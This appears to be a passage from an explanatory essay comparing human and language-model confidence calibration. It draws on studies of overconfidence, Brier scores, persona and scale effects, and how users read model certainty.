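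The psychologists also asked 42 subjects whether they would bet money on the answers to which they had given odds of at least 50 to 1. Thirty-nine agreed, and the bets would have cost them more than $140 in total. In another group, 13 of 19 people accepted real bets, although 12 percent of the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better were wrong. At that error rate, someone who stakes $50 to win $1 loses an average of $5.12 per bet (0.12 × 50 − 0.88 × 1). Most of these people were willing to act on their confidence, which suggests that it was sincere.

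Some experts do much better. Plous cites studies in which weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers showed little or no overconfidence. All of them soon find out whether they were right. By contrast, physicians who judged whether patients had pneumonia were substantially overconfident. The difference could be due to feedback, since a doctor may never learn what was wrong with a patient she sent home. But forecasters also have far more practice at stating probabilities, which may be part of the explanation.

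### The same questions for people and models

In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026) asked 87 people 60 questions about Japan, and asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the same questions 87 times. Twenty questions had two possible answers, 20 had four, and 20 were open-ended, such as "What is the largest lake in Japan?"

| Format | People: right | People: confidence | GPT-4: right | GPT-4: confidence |
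|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 73% | 72% | 87% | 95% |
| Four choices | 73% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| Open-ended | 52% | 56% | 78% | 93% |

GPT-4 was more accurate, but people's confidence was much closer to their accuracy. When the questions became open-ended, people's accuracy fell by 21 points and their confidence by about 15, while GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 10 points and its confidence by only 2 to 4. People look better calibrated in these averages than in the 1977 results, partly because one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's underconfidence. The subjects could still have been wrong on many of the answers they were certain of.

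Newer models do better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave their 200 multiple-choice questions to one human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. Some questions required calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for obscure facts, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book or the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The volunteer's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.105. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, a difference smaller than the models' own variation between runs. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about twice the score it would have gotten by guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence.

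The volunteer's Brier score was nearly the same as the best models', though the volunteer got only 70.5 percent of answers right, compared with 76.0 percent for Claude and 82.7 percent for Gemini. Someone who is right 70.5 percent of the time and always reports 70.5 percent confidence has a Brier score of 0.705 × 0.295, or about 0.208. The volunteer's score was half that. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by little more than a quarter. The volunteer was therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but this was only one person, who could look things up and notice when a search had failed.

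*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, of 19 models with 1,667 adults who had judged whether portraits were real photographs or AI-generated. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, was right 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.5 percent for adults in their twenties. People who were more confident in their ability tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.38), while the models' confidence in each answer was largely uninformative, though it had improved in the newest ones. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is about differences between people and doesn't show that any one person was more confident about the portraits she got right.

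"Calibration" in the study's title mostly refers to a balance between suspicion and trust. People mistook real portraits for fakes about as often as they mistook fakes for real ones. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 caught every fake but called 22.7 percent of the real photographs fake. A model can therefore be excellent at telling two things apart and still be too quick to give one of the two answers.

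People and models also make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment Plous describes, people guessed whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were 68 percent confident but right 53 percent of the time. On easy questions, people are often underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in 11 models, whose confidence averaged 88 percent and accuracy 79 percent.

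In one test, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They then checked the stated chances against official life tables. For guesses within 1 year, the models were 34.2 percent confident, but the true chance was 9.6 percent. For guesses within 20 years, they were 80.5 percent confident, and the true chance was 92.0 percent. From the 1-year range to the 20-year range, the true chance rose by 82 percentage points, but the models' confidence rose by only 46.

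Pride and wishful thinking could explain people's overconfidence, but they can't easily explain why people are underconfident on easy questions. Michael and colleagues favor a simpler explanation, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so changes less than accuracy does. This explanation requires no feelings and would apply equally to people and models. Some models may still be affected less than others. Those that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 0.037 on the life expectancy test, compared with 0.150 for the others.

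People and models are harder to compare at 100 percent confidence. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) put 12 factual questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave 11 of its answers 100 percent confidence and the other 95 percent. The scoring program marked eight answers right, or 67 percent, slightly worse than the people in the 1977 study. But the program rejected at least one correct answer because it included a middle initial that wasn't in the answer key, and 12 questions are too few to show much.

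On a Chinese nursing exam, GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or higher to 232 of its 237 answers, and 165 of those (71 percent) were right. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure* reports 87 percent for Gemini 2.0 Pro by the same measure. An 8 means less than certainty, so these figures aren't equivalent to the ones from 1977. More importantly, GPT-4o gave such high scores to 94 percent of its wrong answers, so the scores barely helped users distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

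### Rewordings and separate conversations

If the colleague is certain on Monday that the meeting is on Tuesday, she will normally still be certain that afternoon, even if someone words the question differently. A model's answers are less stable. In the portrait study, each model took the test six times, each time after seeing a different set of four labeled examples. On average, the models changed their answer at least once on 25.7 percent of the portraits. The figure was 11.4 percent for claude-fable-5 and 36.7 percent for gpt-5.6-terra.

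Some of this variation is random. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same examples twice, it changed 1.5 percent of its answers, compared with 6.8 percent when the examples were different. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 9.1 and 11.4 percent, so most of its changes had nothing to do with the examples. No equivalent figure exists for people because each adult took the test only once. Some of them would probably also have changed their answers about difficult portraits if they had taken it again.

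A model's stated confidence can change even when its accuracy doesn't. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) asked three older models to answer as an expert, as a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' confidence followed stereotypes about these groups, while their accuracy stayed the same. Confidence that changes with the assigned role can't measure only how likely the answer is to be right.

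*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the design of the response scale also affects the confidence a model states, and warned that this could lead users to trust the model too much. Gemini 2.5 Flash was uniformly confident on Oliveira's 12 questions, but on another 24 its confidence tracked its accuracy much better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The first set used a scale from 0 to 100 and the second a scale from 1 to 10, but the questions also differed, so the scale may not explain the difference.

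Human confidence also depends on wording. Plous notes that overconfidence depends partly on how researchers ask people for their confidence. People and models both round their numbers. In Michael and colleagues' life expectancy test, 91 percent of the numbers from models that don't reason at length were multiples of 5, compared with 61 percent for reasoning models. People usually remember what they said before, while a model in a new conversation usually doesn't. Memory helps people stay consistent, though it can also make them repeat a mistake.

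### "Are you sure?"

How much a colleague's confidence should fall when someone asks her "Are you sure?" depends on when that person tends to ask. Suppose she is 90 percent confident, and her listener asks after 60 percent of her wrong answers and 30 percent of her right ones. The question is then twice as likely if she is wrong, so the odds that she is right should fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, or about 82 percent. If the listener asks after every answer, the question is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 90 percent. In both cases she has little reason to abandon her answer, unless the question makes her remember something.

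The 1977 bets were a challenge of this kind, and most people stood by their answers when they should have backed down. The nearest equivalent for models is Kalai and colleagues' test with announced penalties for wrong answers. The models also kept answering when they should have abstained.

A model's confidence can also depend on whose answer it seems to be judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared two prompts that differed only in whether an answer appeared in the model's earlier message or in the user's. The researchers supplied the answer in both cases, so its position was no evidence of whether it was right. They found that models put too much confidence in answers presented as their own. Someone who wants a model to check its work may therefore do better to paste the answer into a new conversation as somebody else's.

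Xu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Before asking models to answer a question, they asked how confident the models were that they could answer it. This reduced overconfidence considerably, perhaps because the models had not yet given an answer that could bias their estimates upward.

These experiments suggest that models hold on to their answers too firmly, but none tests what happens when a user simply expresses doubt. A model could be too confident in its answers and still drop them too easily when a user objects, because agreeing with the user and estimating its own accuracy are different tasks. To test this, researchers would have to challenge right and wrong answers equally often. A model that responds well should drop far more of the wrong ones.

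A challenge works better on people when it asks for reasons. Michael and colleagues cite research in which people became less overconfident after considering why they might be wrong or what information they lacked. They see a parallel in reasoning models, which are better calibrated and often consider possible objections before they answer. But these models may also be better calibrated for other reasons, such as being larger or newer.

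### Following the evidence

People don't update like ideal Bayesians. In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case study of a troubled young man in four parts and asked them the same questions after each part. After the first part, they were right 26 percent of the time and 33 percent confident, which is fairly close. As they read more, their confidence kept rising, but their accuracy hardly improved. By the end, more than 90 percent of them were overconfident. They seem to have treated more information as better information.

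Models can make a similar mistake. *From Evidence to Belief* also gave GPT-3.5 passages that contradicted themselves, with half of the sentences repeated in negated form. On science questions, the model's confidence was 94.5 percent with these passages and 94.3 percent with clean ones. Its accuracy was also about the same, so ignoring the contradictions did no harm. In arithmetic, however, the contradictions lowered its accuracy from 95 to 78 percent but its confidence only from nearly 100 to 95 percent.

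GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did respond sensibly to some differences in a passage's quality. Both were more confident when it cited a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, and when it described a controlled experiment instead of one witness's observation. As in Oskamp's study, though, they weren't always more accurate when they were more confident.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that GPT-4o and a Claude model, like people, criticize someone for reasoning they use themselves. It gave the models a problem that Cao and colleagues had earlier given to people. The problem asks for probabilities before and after some evidence about a man and a woman, and then for a rating of Person X, who has made a judgment of the same kind. Both models gave higher probabilities than people did, before the evidence (a median of 90 for GPT-4o, compared with 80) and after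 it, and rated Person X more harshly.

People's ratings of Person X varied, while Claude gave the same rating for fairness every time. So the models showed the same inconsistency as people, but more strongly and more uniformly. One might expect this from systems that learn from human writing, but the experiment doesn't show where the pattern came from.

### What listeners hear

People work together better when they express how confident they are, because others can then tell when to rely on them and when to check. This works only if listeners interpret that confidence correctly. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes two findings that suggest people read too much confidence into what models write. Steyvers and colleagues found that users had more confidence in models' answers than the models' token probabilities implied. Colombatto and Fleming found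 that people attribute more confidence to an AI system than to another person who gives the same response.

Suppose a model's token probabilities imply a 70 percent chance that a meeting is on Tuesday, and that estimate is accurate. The model writes "The meeting is on Tuesday" without giving the probability, and the user assumes the chance is 90 percent. If she buys a $200 nonrefundable ticket, she thinks her expected loss from a wrong date is $20, but it is $60.

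A model's stated confidence helps a user only if it is accurate. If GPT-4's stated confidence on open-ended questions about Japan is 93 percent but it is right 78 percent of the time, a user who believes the number will be overconfident. She could learn to lower it, as people do with friends and colleagues who always sound too sure. This is harder with a model whose confidence changes with the persona in the prompt or the design of the scale, or when the developer replaces it with a new version.

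Users may also be part of the cause. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and Michael and colleagues point out that this could reward an assured tone if people prefer it. The ratings show whether somebody liked an answer, which is a poor substitute for the feedback a forecaster gets from seeing the next day whether it rained.

### Feeling, commitment and responsibility

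A common claim is that people feel certain and models don't. Cash and colleagues turn this into a testable idea. They say people judge their own answers partly by cues from the experience of answering, such as how easily a name came to mind. They argue that models almost certainly lack such cues, because these depend on feelings, and have to rely more on features of the question.

The study tested this by having 164 people play a version of Pictionary, in which players guess what a sketch shows. Players predicted their scores out of 20 beforehand and estimated them afterwards, without being told which guesses were right. ChatGPT and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times in 2024.

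| Average out of 20 | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

Playing the game made people's estimates of their scores more accurate, reducing the average gap between estimate and score from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. The models' estimates got worse, with Gemini putting its score at 14 sketches when it had usually identified one or none. Neither people nor models were consistently better at judging their own accuracy when predicting football results, a task in which the experience of answering is of little use.

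These results fit the idea that people learn something from the experience of answering, but they don't show that a feeling makes the difference. The assessment that Gemma 3 stores as it finishes an answer could serve the same purpose as a feeling of ease, whether or not the model feels anything. The models in the Pictionary game were also early ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on models' knowledge of their own thinking, describes a study in which GPT-5 could report on its own decision processes about as well as people can, while GPT-4o could not.

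A person's confidence may also differ from a model's because it is about herself. If the colleague remembers reading the agenda, she knows something about her own reliability that an equally intelligent stranger doesn't. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested 20 leading models on six benchmarks and found that Claude's judgments of its own performance described Gemini's performance just as well. The models seem mostly to estimate how hard a question is for models in general.

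Human confidence also depends heavily on what is hard for everyone. In the Pictionary game, people and ChatGPT were largely more confident about the same words (a correlation of 0.88). But this figure averages over many people, which hides what each person knew about herself. A fair test would check whether one person's confidence predicts her own answers better than it predicts a similar person's.

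Claims about commitment and responsibility are harder to test. When the colleague says she is certain, she risks her reputation, and if she is wrong, she may owe someone the price of a ticket. A model that writes "100%" loses nothing if the answer is wrong. If the mistake does harm, people will hold the developer responsible, or the person who relied on the model. These differences are in how people treat each other's claims, and they would remain even if a model were perfectly calibrated.

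But a person's commitment doesn't make her more likely to be right. The people who committed themselves by accepting bets in 1977 were still wrong far too often. The psychologist Joan Sieber found in 1974 that people became more overconfident when they had stronger incentives to do well.
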